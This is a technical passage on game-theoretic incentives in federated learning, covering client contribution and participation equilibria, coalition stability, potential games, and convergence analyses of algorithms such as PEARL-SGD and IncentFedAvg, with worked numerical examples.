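The circle does have an equilibrium if clients can choose at random whether to contribute. Procaccia and colleagues proved that such a mixed equilibrium always exists in their model, where clients also have accuracy targets, although an equilibrium in fixed contributions may not. Suppose a good enough model is worth 1 to a client and contributing reduces its payoff by 0.1. If each client contributes with probability 0.9, a client that contributes has a payoff of 0.9. A client that doesn't contribute gets a good model 90% of the time, so its expected payoff is also 0.9 and neither choice is better.

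By symmetry, the three clients have the same average weight. If they draw again every round, the weights fluctuate around that average, and the sampling theorems discussed earlier treat this as noise. If they draw once and keep the result, at least one client has a weight of zero in 27% of cases, and further training doesn't correct this.

Procaccia and colleagues defend accuracy targets as a shorthand for smoother preferences. A client that balances accuracy against cost will stop contributing data at some level of accuracy, which can be called its target. This works for a single client while the others' contributions are fixed, but the level can change when the others change theirs.

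Because of this difference, games in which clients have fixed targets can leave the aggregation weights undetermined even when costs rise. In the earlier game with rising costs, two equal clients contribute 500 examples each. If both instead only want a model worth 0.9, any split of 1,000 examples is an equilibrium, because neither client can contribute less without missing the target and neither has a reason to contribute more.

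### Reaching an equilibrium

An equilibrium predicts the weights only if clients find it. Murhekar and colleagues let every client repeatedly change its contribution by a small step in the direction that raises its own net payoff. Let $L$ bound the rate at which one client's marginal payoff changes with any client's contribution. If the game is strongly monotone with constant $\lambda$, the clients come within $\varepsilon$ of an equilibrium, measured by how large their remaining adjustments are, after

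$$\frac{2m^2L^2}{\lambda^2}\log\frac{g_0}{\varepsilon}$$

steps, where $g_0$ is the size of the first adjustment. The number of steps grows with the square of the number of clients.

They state that the theorem covers payoffs that depend only on the total amount of data, but it does not when prices are flat. The game is then monotone but not strongly monotone, as it was for the two hospitals, which is also why the starting point determined the final split in the two-client game. With the rising costs $\theta_iN_i^2/2$ and equal payoffs, the theorem's condition holds with $\lambda$ equal to the smallest $\theta_i$.

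Their experiments use a flat price of 0.005 per image, so the theorem does not cover them. They also train a new model for 50 rounds after every change in contributions. The clients therefore need many complete training runs to settle on how much to contribute, and the aggregation weights stay constant within each run.

### What clients lose by not cooperating

Blum and colleagues measure the waste by the price of stability, which is the total contribution in the best equilibrium divided by the smallest total that would meet every client's target. They show that with $k$ clients this ratio can be as large as a constant multiple of $\sqrt k$, even when payoffs are linear.

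For example, in a version of their construction with 101 clients, one general hospital treats every kind of patient and 100 specialist hospitals treat one kind each. Every hospital needs a score of 1. Each unit of data a hospital contributes adds 1 to its own score. A unit from the general hospital also adds 0.1 to each specialist's score, and a unit from a specialist adds 0.1 to the general hospital's. Specialists don't help one another. The smallest total contribution that meets every hospital's need is 10 units, all from the general hospital, which raises each specialist's score to 1.

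But the general hospital needs only one unit for itself, so it would cut back. In the only equilibrium, each specialist supplies its own unit and the general hospital supplies nothing, since it already gets a score of 10 from the others. The total is 100 units instead of 10. The general hospital has all the weight in the solution that uses the least data and none at equilibrium, so the two solutions also produce different models.

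Blum and colleagues also found conditions under which an equilibrium uses no more data than necessary. Suppose that payoffs are linear, all targets are equal, and the matrix describing how much clients help one another is symmetric and positive semidefinite. In the equilibrium with the least total data, the clients that contribute then provide the smallest total that meets their own targets. If every client contributes, this is also the smallest total that meets everyone's targets. Every client is sure to contribute if, for each client, one unit of its own data helps it more than one unit from each of the others combined.

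The price of stability counts only the examples needed to reach fixed targets. In the game with $w=0.5$, two clients that both required a model worth 0.9 would contribute 667 examples each, the smallest total that meets both targets. The planner preferred 816 each because that produces a better model, but the price of stability does not include the value of that improvement.

Equilibria can also differ in how much data clients contribute. In an example from Procaccia and colleagues, Alice and Bob both need a model that handles two kinds of case, but Alice rarely meets the second kind and Bob rarely meets the first. If the rare kind makes up 2% of each client's data, one example from each client covers both kinds with a probability of 96%. If Bob contributes nothing, Alice needs 160 examples to reach the same probability. Both arrangements are equilibria, because neither client can contribute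 less and still reach 96%. Alice's weight is one half in the first equilibrium and 1 in the second.

They also constructed problems in which even the best equilibrium requires far more data than cooperation. For example, suppose Bob has a rare kind of case that would tell Alice whether any of her many conditions need special treatment. Getting these cases wrong lowers Bob's accuracy so little that he contributes no data in any equilibrium, so Alice has to collect examples of every condition. The price of stability grows without limit as the tolerated error $\varepsilon$ shrinks, but only in proportion to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Tightening the tolerance from 1% to 0.01% roughly doubles it at most.

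A planner would struggle to calculate the minimum number of examples clients must contribute. Procaccia and colleagues proved that just checking whether a given number is enough is NP-hard, even with one client, so no fast exact method exists unless P equals NP. The planner can instead approximate the minimum with a linear program, because training goes wrong only if the data fail to distinguish the true model from a bad one. The probability that no example separates two candidate models is a product of one factor per example, so its logarithm is linear in the contributions. On handwriting data with 5 to 50 candidate models, the linear program's solutions used 1.7 to 4.2 times the minimum number of examples.

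This planner must know how often each client's data distinguish each pair of models and be able to enforce contributions. Procaccia and colleagues add payments so that clients report the data truthfully.

Clients can easily free-ride under ordinary federated averaging. Blum and colleagues trained a network on handwritten characters, starting from a model with 55% accuracy, with four clients that each had 1,600 training images and wanted 70% accuracy. When one client used only a quarter of its images, it still reached its target after ten epochs in 94% of cases. Training alone, no client reached 70% with half its images or fewer. With an algorithm that requires smaller contributions from clients close to their targets, the client using a quarter of its images reached its target in 45% of cases.

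Full contribution isn't the right benchmark either. Murhekar and colleagues simulated ten clients with 100 images of digits each. The clients' combined net payoff was 4.91 when they all used every image and 5.34 when each chose how many to use, because the burden of using the last images outweighed their benefit.

### Joining or training alone

In practice, a hospital may decide only whether to take part, and then use all its data. Yi, Niu and Wei (2025), in *Incentive Analysis for Agent Participation in Federated Learning*, studied this choice for $m$ clients with $n$ examples each. The clients' data have means $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_m$, spaced evenly at a distance $\Delta$. A client that trains alone bears a loss of $a/n$, where $a$ is a constant that depends on the task. If $k$ clients take part, each of them bears

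$$\frac{a}{kn}+|\mu_i-\bar\mu|,$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the average of the participants' means. More participants reduce the first term, but participants with unusual data pull the model away from the rest.

With 20 clients at positions 1 to 20, $a=790$ and $n=100$, a client that trains alone has a loss of 7.9. If 15 adjacent clients take part, the two at the edges are 7 steps from the average and have a loss of 7.53, so they stay. A sixteenth would have a loss of 7.99, so it stays out. The client in the middle has a loss of only 0.53, so clients with typical data benefit far more than those at the edges.

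Yi and colleagues proved that in any equilibrium where at least one client joins, the participants are neighbours. They also proved that the number of participants is $2a/(n\Delta)$ rounded down, except in borderline cases and when this value exceeds $m$ or falls below 1. If $\Delta$ is zero, all clients can join. In the example, if each client had 200 data points instead of 100, only 7 would join, because clients with more data need one another less.

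The theory predicts how many clients join but not which ones. Any 15 neighbouring clients out of the 20 form an equilibrium, giving six possible groups with averages from 8 to 13. Everyone staying out is also an equilibrium, because a client that joins alone gets the same model as before. Two neighbours that joined together would cut their loss from 7.9 to 4.45, so this equilibrium holds only if clients cannot coordinate.

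When the equilibrium number of participants is unique and odd, the equilibria with participants also minimise the clients' total loss. In the example, the total loss is 103.4 with 15 participants and 158 with none. This result is much better than those for contributions, partly because clients cannot hold back data once they join. Yi and colleagues note that it may also depend on the even spacing.

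They then let the clients decide again after each complete training run whether to join. Leaving in the middle of training raises different problems, because the objective then depends on the model. With complete information, the clients can sustain a good equilibrium by threatening to all stay out forever if anyone deviates. This requires them to know one another's data and agree on a group in advance.

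A simpler rule needs only the number of participants and the average of their means, both of which the server announces. Each client joins or drops out if doing so would have given it a lower loss than its latest one. From any start with at least one participant, the clients reach the neighbourhood of an equilibrium in finite time.

The clients may never settle completely. If 16 of the 20 take part, the two at the edges both leave. With 14 participants, both would gain by joining, so they return, and the cycle repeats forever. The average does not change, but the weights of the two clients alternate between 1/16 and 0. Letting one client move at a time would avoid this, though someone would have to schedule the moves.

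In this game, new participants attract their neighbours until the group reaches its equilibrium size. Beyond that size, new participants drive others out. In *Mechanism Design for Federated Learning with Non-Monotonic Network Effects*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) also find that participation can affect other clients positively or negatively.

Zal, Marchioro and Badia (2025), in *Evaluating Coalition Stability in Federated Learning Under Voluntary Client Participation*, looked for such equilibria in real data. They split a spam dataset and a dataset of body movements among ten clients with about 350 examples each, and tested all 1,013 possible groups of two or more clients. Full participation was an equilibrium in 95 to 100 of 100 trials, depending on the dataset and the type of model.

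Other equilibria often existed alongside full participation. With decision trees on the spam data, smaller groups formed equilibria 90 times in the 100 trials, with an average accuracy of 75% compared with 92% for the full group. When the researchers corrupted some clients' data, full participation remained an equilibrium about 90% of the time as long as more than 40% of the clients had good data. It was least often an equilibrium when nine of the ten clients had bad data, because the one with good data did better alone.

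These experiments leave out the cost of taking part and measure every client's accuracy on the same test data. The clients therefore differ in data quality but all want the same model. In the theory, groups of neighbours form because clients want different models, a case these experiments do not test.

### Choosing partners

Clients that do not want to join a group of all clients may still want to join a smaller one. *Collaboration Equilibrium in Federated Learning* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives each client its own model and finds the smallest set of partners that makes that model as good as possible. These needs form a graph, with an arrow to each client from every partner it needs. If the members of a group all need one another, directly or through a chain, and need nobody else, they have no reason to admit anyone or to split up. The algorithm removes such groups, lets the remaining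 clients look for partners among themselves, and repeats. It runs in polynomial time and avoids checking every way to divide the clients into groups, of which there are 115,975 for ten clients.

A client can end up training alone even though it would gain from training with others. In an example with six clients, three need one another, two others form a pair, and the sixth is left alone because no other client needs it. In an extreme case, the clients' datasets come from the same distribution and are nested, with each contained in the next. The client with the largest dataset gains nothing from the others and withdraws. The second largest then has nobody to learn from and withdraws, and so on until all the clients train alone. In the contribution game, small clients could rely on the data of large ones, but here they cannot, because a client that gains nothing does not take part.

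Donahue and Kleinberg (2021), in *Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning*, keep the weights of federated averaging and let clients divide into groups that each train one model. The task is to estimate a mean. Client $j$ has $n_j$ examples, $\mu_e$ is the average variance of the examples around their client's true mean, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the true means across clients. If a group has $S$ examples in total, client $j$'s expected squared error is

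$$\frac{\mu_e}{S}+\sigma^2\Big(\sum_{i\ne j}p_i^2+(1-p_j)^2\Big).$$

The first term is noise, which shrinks as the group grows. The second measures how far the other clients pull the estimate away from client $j$'s own mean, and it shrinks as client $j$'s weight grows.

The table gives the errors in an example from Donahue and Kleinberg with $\mu_e=10$, $\sigma^2=1$ and clients with 1, 8 and 15 examples. The last column is the average error, weighted by each client's number of examples.

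| Groups | Client with 1 | Client with 8 | Client with 15 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All alone | 10.000 | 1.250 | 0.667 | 1.250 |
| 1 and 8 together | 2.691 | 1.136 | 0.667 | 0.907 |
| 1 and 15 together | 2.383 | 1.250 | 0.633 | 0.911 |
| 8 and 15 together | 10.000 | 1.285 | 0.677 | 1.268 |
| All together | 1.837 | 1.253 | 0.670 | 0.913 |

The smallest client prefers that all three train together, but the other two do slightly better alone. Grouping the client with 1 example and the client with 8 gives the lowest average error. This arrangement is unstable because the smallest client would rather join the largest, which would also benefit. The only stable arrangement groups the smallest and largest clients, and its average error is 0.45% higher than the lowest.

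An arrangement is individually stable if no client wants to move to another group whose members would all accept it. Donahue and Kleinberg proved that the average error in the worst such arrangement is at most nine times the lowest possible. The true worst-case ratio may be much lower, since the factor of nine comes from bounding several kinds of client separately. If every client has at least $\mu_e/\sigma^2$ examples, all stable arrangements are optimal. If every client has at most that many, no subset of clients would all gain by leaving the group that contains every client.

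An optimal arrangement can also be found easily by adding clients to a single group, from smallest to largest, until the next client would do better alone. Waste is bounded here, unlike in the setting studied by Procaccia and colleagues, mostly because clients choose only their partners. They cannot save money by collecting less data, and in any stable group each does at least as well as it would alone.

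### Contributing to gain influence

The formula of Donahue and Kleinberg takes the amounts of data as fixed. If clients choose how much to contribute, they have another reason to contribute more, because doing so pulls the model towards their own data. Suppose two clients contribute equally, with $S$ examples in total. One more example from client 1 lowers its own error by $\mu_e/S^2+\sigma^2/S$ and changes client 2's by $-\mu_e/S^2+\sigma^2/S$. The $\sigma^2/S$ terms come from client 1's greater influence on the model, which lowers its error by as much as it raises client 2's. Once $S$ exceeds $\mu_e/\sigma^2$, extra examples from one client raise the other's error overall.

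Let $\mu_e=1{,}000$ and $\sigma^2=1$, and let each example cost 0.001 in the same units as the error. The best total is 1,414 examples, as in the first game, but at equilibrium the clients contribute 1,618. They now contribute too much because each tries to keep the other from dominating the model. Both are still slightly better off than if they trained alone, since each client's error and cost add up to 1.93 instead of 2.00.

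Cheaper data make this worse. At a cost of 0.0002 per example, the best total is 3,162 examples and the equilibrium total is 5,854. Each client's error plus cost is then 1.26, compared with 0.89 if it trained alone on 2,236 examples, so both would leave. Whether clients contribute too little or too much therefore depends on how different their data are and on the cost per example. Models in which other clients' data never hurt can produce only contributions that are too small.

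## Equilibrium theory: when an equilibrium is also the minimum of one function

Gradient descent works because every small enough step lowers the same function. In a game, each client follows the slope of its own payoff, and there may be no single function that all their steps improve. If such a function exists, selfish clients act like a single optimiser, and much of the convergence theory for optimisation applies. Otherwise, they may circle an equilibrium without ever reaching it.

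### Potential games

A game is a potential game if there is a function $\Phi$ of all the clients' choices that changes by exactly as much as a client's payoff whenever that client alone changes its choice. The contribution game with flat prices is an example. Client $i$'s payoff there was $1-100/S-0.0001N_i$, and the potential is

$$\Phi=1-\frac{100}{S}-0.0001\,S.$$

One more example from client 1 raises both $S$ and $N_1$ by one, so its payoff and the potential change by the same amount. The potential is highest at $S=1{,}000$, the equilibrium total. It depends only on the total, so this game leaves the weights undetermined. The potential includes the model's value once, however many clients use the model, whereas the clients' combined payoff, which a planner would maximise, includes it $m$ times. The planner's best total therefore grows with the number of clients, while the equilibrium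 total does not.

*On Characterizations of Potential and Ordinal Potential Games* (2024) gives a test for smooth payoffs on a convex set of choices. A potential exists exactly when, for every pair of clients $i$ and $j$, $j$'s choice has the same effect on $i$'s marginal payoff as $i$'s choice has on $j$'s. In the contribution game, both effects are $-200/S^3$.

If client 2 values accuracy twice as much as client 1, the two effects differ by a factor of two. Halving client 2's payoff makes them equal without changing client 2's choices. Liu and colleagues therefore use a looser definition, the weighted potential game, which allows each client's payoff to be scaled by a fixed positive factor.

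When clients' data differ, no fixed factor makes the two effects equal at all contribution levels. In the earlier game where the other client's examples count half as much as one's own, the effects are equal if both clients contribute 750 examples, but one is about twice the other if they contribute 1,000 and 500. This game therefore has no potential, although it has an equilibrium.

*An α-potential game framework for N-player dynamic games* (2024) extends the idea to such cases by letting the change in payoff and the change in $\Phi$ differ by up to $\alpha$. The more asymmetric the second derivatives, the larger $\alpha$ is. At the maximum of $\Phi$, no client can gain more than $\alpha$ by changing only its own choice, so maximising $\Phi$ finds a near-equilibrium if the asymmetry is small.

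When a game's potential is written as a loss, its minimum is always an equilibrium, but the game can also have equilibria where the potential is higher. In the joining game of Yi and colleagues, everyone staying out is an equilibrium, although two neighbours could both gain by joining together. For two such clients, the potential is 4.45 if both join and 7.9 otherwise.

### A game that goes round in circles

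Suppose client 1 picks a number $x_1$ to minimise $x_1x_2$, while client 2 picks $x_2$ to minimise $-x_1x_2$. The only equilibrium is $(0,0)$. Client 1's gradient is $x_2$ and client 2's is $-x_1$, so the cross-derivatives are $1$ and $-1$. Because these differ, the game has no potential.

If both clients take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, the new choices are $x_1-0.1x_2$ and $x_2+0.1x_1$. The squared distance from the equilibrium becomes

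$$(x_1-0.1x_2)^2+(x_2+0.1x_1)^2=1.01\,(x_1^2+x_2^2),$$

so the distance grows by about 0.5% a step. The clients go round the equilibrium once every 63 steps and end each lap about 37% further out. Starting at a distance of 1, they are about 145 away after 1,000 steps. Smaller steps slow the spiral but never turn it inward. Gradient descent on one function could not behave like this, because with small steps the function would have to fall all the way round and still return to its starting value. In a potential game, as *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (2019) explains, simultaneous gradient descent by all the players is gradient descent on a single function.

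Simultaneous gradient steps can converge even in a game without a potential. If each client also has a cost of $0.05x_i^2$, the cross-derivatives remain $1$ and $-1$, so there is still no potential, but the distance to the equilibrium now shrinks by 0.5% a step. The added cost makes the game strongly monotone, with $\mu=0.1$. The original game is only monotone, which does not guarantee convergence.

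### Choosing effort for a shared reward

Liu and colleagues design the server's reward so that the game has a potential. Client $i$ chooses its effort $s_i$, the number of passes it makes through its data in each round, between a minimum and a maximum. Its aggregation weight $p_i$ stays fixed at its share of the data. Its payoff per round is

$$u_i=\lambda s_i\sum_j p_js_j-c_is_i^2,$$

where $c_i$ is the client's cost coefficient and $\lambda$ is a reward factor that the server sets. The reward per unit of effort rises with everyone's effort, so clients encourage one another to work harder. In the contribution game they did the opposite.

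Client $j$'s effort changes client $i$'s marginal payoff by $\lambda p_j$ per unit, and client $i$'s effort changes client $j$'s by $\lambda p_i$. Multiplying each client's payoff by its own weight makes both effects $\lambda p_ip_j$, so this is a weighted potential game. Efforts have upper and lower limits, so the potential has a maximum, which is an equilibrium. The game therefore has at least one equilibrium.

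With two equal clients, $c_i=1$ and efforts between 1 and 5, client 1's best response to client 2's effort $s_2$ is $\lambda s_2/(4-2\lambda)$, limited to that range. At $\lambda=1.3$ each client's best response is 93% of the other's effort, so both end at the minimum of 1. At $\lambda=1.4$ it is 117%, so both end at the maximum of 5. At $\lambda=4/3$ each client's best response is to match the other exactly, so any equal effort from 1 to 5 is an equilibrium.

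For any number of clients, Liu and colleagues proved that the equilibrium is unique unless $\lambda$ equals a critical value $\lambda^*$, which solves

$$\sum_i\frac{\lambda^*}{2c_i/p_i-\lambda^*}=1.$$

The theorem assumes that each client keeps the same effort in every round. If clients can instead spread a total budget unevenly over the rounds, swapping the efforts of two rounds gives another equilibrium.

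At $\lambda^*$ the potential usually has a flat ridge of equally high points, and the equilibrium jumps from one end of the ridge to the other as $\lambda$ crosses $\lambda^*$. The clients' payoffs differ greatly along the ridge. In the two-client game, each client earns 0.33 at the low end and 8.33 at the high end. The potential is flat despite this difference because it tracks only what a client gains by moving alone, and here the clients gain by moving together.

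Liu and colleagues computed the equilibria for 1,000 simulated clients with equal amounts of data, then trained models with the resulting efforts. The table gives the accuracy in classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The last column is calculated from the payoff formula.

| Reward factor $\lambda$ | Average passes per round | Accuracy | Average reward per client per round |
|---|---|---|---|
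| 1.99 | 1.00 | 53.5% | 2 |
| 2.90 | 1.32 | 52.3% | 5 |
| 2.91 | 16.41 | 79.6% | 784 |
| 4.69 | 25.05 | 81.9% | 2,943 |

Liu and colleagues recommend a reward factor just above the jump, since larger ones add little accuracy. But crossing the jump multiplies the server's bill by about 155, and their model doesn't include the server's budget. A server that slightly misjudged the clients' costs could get almost no effort or a very large bill.

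They also proved that clients reach the equilibrium by taking turns playing best responses, provided that $\lambda\ne\lambda^*$ and each payoff is concave in the client's own effort. Every best response raises the potential by at least a fixed multiple of the squared change in effort. The potential is bounded above, so the changes shrink to zero. In the two-client game at $\lambda=1.3$, clients that start at 5 move to 4.64, 4.31, 4.00 and so on, and reach the minimum after 22 moves. At $\lambda^*$, the equilibrium they reach can depend on who moves first. From efforts of 2 and 5, both clients end at 5 if the first client moves first, and at 2 if the second does.

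The potential is a function of the clients' efforts and has no direct connection to the training loss. Near the jump, a client with a cost of 1 makes about twice as many passes as one with a cost of 2, unless the lower-cost client reaches its maximum. Federated averaging then gives the lower-cost client about twice the effective weight, as the earlier result on unequal local steps showed. If phones with fast chips tend to hold different data from slow ones, the equilibrium would tilt the model towards the fast phones' data.

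### Each client's model as its move

The clients discussed so far choose amounts of data or effort. In *Multiplayer Federated Learning* (Yoon, Choudhury and Loizou, 2025), each client $i$ instead chooses a whole model $x_i$, and its loss $f_i(x_1,\dots,x_m)$ may depend on every client's model. The server does not average the models, so there are no aggregation weights to manipulate. The goal is to find a Nash equilibrium in the models.

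Personalised federated learning, which gives each client a model suited to its own data, fits this form. Suppose each client minimises its loss on its own data plus a penalty for differing from the others. In the earlier convex example, client 1 then minimises $x_1^2/2+(x_1-x_2)^2/2$ and client 2 minimises $(x_2-1)^2/2+(x_1-x_2)^2/2$. At equilibrium, $x_1=1/3$ and $x_2=2/3$, and each client has a loss of 0.056 on its own data, compared with 0.125 for the averaged model at 0.5.

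This game has a potential, which is the sum of the two data losses and one copy of the penalty. A planner minimizing the sum of the clients' losses would count the penalty twice and choose 0.4 and 0.6, which are closer together than the equilibrium models. If only client 1's loss included the penalty, client 2's model would affect client 1's gradient, but client 1's model would not affect client 2's gradient. Multiplying the clients' losses by positive factors could not make these effects equal, so the game would have no potential.

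### PEARL-SGD

Yoon and colleagues' algorithm, PEARL-SGD (per-player local stochastic gradient descent), doesn't need a potential. Each round goes as follows.

1. The server sends every client the current models of all the clients.
2. Each client takes $\tau$ gradient steps of size $\eta$ on its own model, using small batches of its data and holding the other models fixed at the versions it received.
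3. Each client uploads its new model, and the server puts the models side by side for the next round.

The convergence proofs treat all the models as one long vector $x$. Let $F(x)$ be the vector of the clients' gradients, each taken with respect to the client's own model, and let $x^*$ be an equilibrium. The main conditions are:

- Each client's loss is convex and smooth in its own model, whatever the others do.
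- $F$ is quasi-strongly monotone, meaning $\langle F(x),x-x^*\rangle\ge\mu\|x-x^*\|^2$ for some $\mu>0$. A joint step against $F$ therefore always heads at least partly towards the equilibrium. Strong monotonicity compares every pair of points, while this condition compares each point only with $x^*$.
- $F$ is star-cocoercive, meaning $\langle F(x),x-x^*\rangle\ge\|F(x)\|^2/\ell$ for some $\ell$. This limits how strong the gradients can be relative to their pull towards the equilibrium, and so prevents overshooting when steps are small.

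The cycling example violates the second condition because the left-hand side is always zero in that example. The condition also rules out a second equilibrium, because $F$ would be zero there, which would make the left-hand side zero when the condition requires it to be positive.

Yoon and colleagues proved that, under these conditions, the clients' models converge to the equilibrium at a geometric rate if the clients compute exact gradients. They also proved that with noisy gradients and a constant step size, the models approach the equilibrium at a geometric rate but only get within some distance of it. If the step size shrinks over time, the models converge to the equilibrium despite the noise, but more slowly.

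Balani, Yoon and Loizou (2026), in *Compressed Per-Player Local Methods for Multiplayer Federated Learning*, corrected some constants in the second result. After $R$ rounds, their bound on the expected squared distance is

$$(1-\eta\tau\mu\zeta)^R\,\|x_0-x^*\|^2+\frac{\eta\tau B}{\mu\zeta},\qquad \zeta=2-\eta\tau\Big(\ell+\frac{2(\tau-1)}{\tau}L\sqrt{\frac{\ell}{3\mu}}\Big),$$

where $L$ bounds how fast a client's gradient changes with its own model, and $B$ is proportional to the variance of the gradients. The step size must be at most $1/\big(\ell\tau+2(\tau-1)L\sqrt{\ell/\mu}\big)$ and small enough to keep $\zeta$ positive.

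### Too many local steps

Let client 1's loss be $x_1^2/2+2x_1x_2$ and client 2's be $x_2^2/2-2x_1x_2$. The equilibrium is $(0,0)$, with $\mu=1$, $\ell=5$ and $L=1$. With one exact step of size 0.1 per round, the bound guarantees that the squared distance to the equilibrium falls by at least 15% a round, and the actual decrease is exactly 15%. The table gives results for more local steps of the same size.

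| Local steps per round | Change in distance from equilibrium per round |
|---|---|
| 1 | −7.8% |
| 2 | −10.5% |
| 3 | −9.2% |
| 5 | +1.0% |
| 10 | +34.8% |

With many steps, each client gets close to its best response to the others' old models, and those responses overshoot. If both clients gave exact best responses, the distance would double every round. In *PEARL-Prox*, Yoon and Loizou call this player drift. It resembles client drift in federated averaging, which moves the model to the wrong place, but player drift can stop the models from converging at all.

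Smaller steps prevent the divergence. Five steps of size 0.04 shrink the distance by 10.5% a round, the same as two steps of size 0.1, so extra local steps help little in this game without noise. They help when gradients are noisy, because high accuracy then requires small steps, and clients can take many of them between uploads.

This saving is limited because part of the noise error in the bound grows with $(\eta\tau)^2$. Reaching a squared distance of $\varepsilon$ therefore requires $\eta\tau$ to be at most about $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so the number of rounds grows at least like $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$. Making the squared distance a hundred times smaller takes about ten times as many rounds.

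In PEARL-Prox, each client instead minimises its loss plus a penalty for moving away from its previous model, and solves this problem accurately before uploading. In the example above, adding a penalty of $2(x_i-x_i^{\text{old}})^2$ replaces the doubling with a fall of 10.6% a round. Clients can use as much local computation as they need to average out the noise, so the number of rounds grows only like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

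Long local training also works when clients affect one another weakly. If the coupling in the example were 0.1 instead of 2, exact best responses would cut the distance to the equilibrium tenfold every round. *Decoupled SGDA for Games with Intermittent Strategy Communication* (2025) uses the same update as PEARL-SGD. According to Balani and colleagues, its analysis focuses on such weakly coupled games with exact gradients.

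### Compressed communication

A server that averages models sends each client one model per round, but in PEARL-SGD each client has to download everyone's. For 100 hospitals, that is 100 models per hospital per round. To reduce this traffic, clients can compress what they send, for example by picking half the parameters at random, doubling them and setting the rest to zero. The compressed values are right on average, but a parameter of 0.5 always arrives as 0 or 1, so the error persists even at the equilibrium.

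Balani and colleagues have clients compress the change in their model over the round instead. The changes shrink as the models approach the equilibrium, and the compression error shrinks with them. For example, a change of 0.001 arrives as 0 or 0.002. They proved that with exact gradients the models converge geometrically to the equilibrium. With noisy gradients, the models still stop short of it, and compression can leave them further away.

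A standard technique called variance reduction removes the remaining error. Each client computes its gradient on all its data at the start of a round, then uses it to correct the small-batch gradients that follow. This restores exact convergence, with or without compression, but requires a full pass through the data every round.

In a simulation, ten radios each estimated which frequencies licensed transmitters were using, with a penalty for estimates that differed from those of their two neighbours. With 20 local steps per round, the variance-reduced method reached the equilibrium in fewer than 1,000 rounds, while PEARL-SGD stalled near it. Each radio's model had only eight parameters. The penalties are symmetric, so this game also has a potential function, although the method doesn't use it.

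### Non-convex games

None of the guarantees for PEARL-SGD covers general non-convex games, and neural networks usually violate their conditions. Quasi-strong monotonicity, for example, allows only one equilibrium, but reordering a network's hidden units leaves its predictions unchanged. If every client in the personalised game reorders its units in the same way, the data losses and the distances between models stay the same, so the reordered models form another equilibrium.

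Later work on the algorithm has not removed this restriction. PEARL-Prox relies on the same assumptions as PEARL-SGD, and Balani and colleagues also require convexity in each client's own model and quasi-strong monotonicity. No published extension appears to cover general non-convex games.

Stronger guarantees are possible if the game has a potential. When every client takes one exact step per round, the clients descend the potential together and, by the inequality from optimisation theory, approach a stationary point even if the potential is non-convex. *A Stationarity-Based Regret Framework for Time-Varying Nonconvex Composite Optimization* (2026) gives a related guarantee outside federated learning. Its players share one smooth, possibly non-convex function, and each adds its own convex term, so the shared function plus all the convex terms is a potential. The players reach an approximate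 first-order Nash equilibrium, at which no player can improve much by making a small change.

A first-order equilibrium is weaker than a Nash equilibrium, because a client can be at a stationary point that does not minimize its loss, such as the local maximum of the earlier loss $(x^2-1)^2$. If the clients share one averaged model and choose only their contributions, as in Maleki and colleagues, the game over contributions can be strongly monotone even when the model's loss is non-convex.

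## Convergence proofs when contributions settle independently of the model

The theorems on training took the weights as given, and most of the games left out training. In IncentFedAvg, an algorithm by Maleki and colleagues, clients adjust their contributions and train the model during the same rounds. The contributions determine the weights, and the weights determine the objective that training minimises, but the model has no effect on the contributions. The proof can therefore solve the game first and then treat training as federated averaging with weights that are wrong at first and later become correct.

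### The two-level problem

Let $a_i(N)$ be client $i$'s payoff and $c_i(N)$ its cost when the clients contribute $N=(N_1,\dots,N_m)$. The problem is

$$\min_x\ \sum_i p_i(N^*)\,f_i(x),\qquad N_i^*\ \text{minimises}\ c_i(N)-a_i(N)\ \text{over}\ N_i^{\min}\le N_i\le N_i^{\max},$$

where each client takes the others' equilibrium contributions as given. The server cannot simply minimise the objective on the left, because it does not know $N^*$ when training starts.

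The same difficulty arises whenever an objective depends on an unknown parameter that a separate process is still learning. Ahmadi and Shanbhag (2014) studied this for general convex problems in *On the resolution of misspecified convex optimization and monotone variational inequality problems*. Learning the parameter first and optimising afterwards makes any remaining learning error permanent, and learning rarely finishes exactly. In their test on scheduling five power generators, stopping the learning after 1,000 steps left a relative error of 6.5% in the final cost, compared with 0.04% after 15,000 steps.

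An unknown parameter can be learned during optimisation by taking one learning step and one optimisation step at a time. For smooth convex problems, this adds an error proportional to $q^K+1/K$ after $K$ steps, where $q<1$ is the factor by which each learning step shrinks the parameter's error, so the usual $1/K$ rate still holds. IncentFedAvg applies the idea to federated averaging and non-convex losses, with the equilibrium contributions as the unknown parameter.

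### One round of IncentFedAvg

Round $r$ goes as follows.

1. The server sends every client the current model $\hat x_r$ and the list of all contributions $N_r$.
2. Client $i$ draws a random subset of $N_{i,r}$ of its examples.
3. Starting from $\hat x_r$, it takes $H$ gradient steps of size $\gamma$, each on an example drawn from this subset.
4. It adjusts its contribution for the next round to
$$N_{i,r+1}=\Pi_i\big[N_{i,r}-\tilde\gamma F_i(N_r)\big],\qquad F_i=\frac{\partial c_i}{\partial N_i}-\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial N_i},$$
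where $\tilde\gamma$ is a second step size and $\Pi_i$ moves any value outside the client's limits to the nearest limit.
5. It uploads its copy of the model and $N_{i,r+1}$.
6. The server computes $p_{i,r+1}=N_{i,r+1}/\sum_jN_{j,r+1}$ and averages the copies with these weights.

Every client takes $H$ steps regardless of how much data it contributes, so unequal work does not distort the weights. The game adds almost no traffic because each client downloads only $m$ extra numbers and uploads one. Murhekar and colleagues trained a new model after every change in contributions, whereas here the clients look for the equilibrium during a single training run.

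### The contributions settle at a fixed rate

Maleki and colleagues assume that the game is strongly monotone with constant $\mu_F$, and that $F$ changes by at most $L_F$ times the change in contributions. The game then has exactly one equilibrium. If $\tilde\gamma\le\mu_F/L_F^2$,

$$\|N_r-N^*\|\le\rho^r\,\|N_0-N^*\|,\qquad \rho=1-\tfrac12\mu_F\tilde\gamma.$$

The proof compares $N_r$ with $N^*$, which the adjustment in step 4 leaves unchanged. Moving two points to the nearest values within the limits never increases the distance between them. So one adjustment multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by at most $1-2\mu_F\tilde\gamma+L_F^2\tilde\gamma^2$, which is at most $\rho^2$ for the permitted step sizes. The argument does not involve the model or the noise in its gradients.

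The weights follow the contributions:

$$|p_{i,r}-p_i^*|\le\delta_r=\delta_0\rho^r,\qquad \delta_0=\frac{(m-1)\,\|N_0-N^*\|}{S^*}.$$

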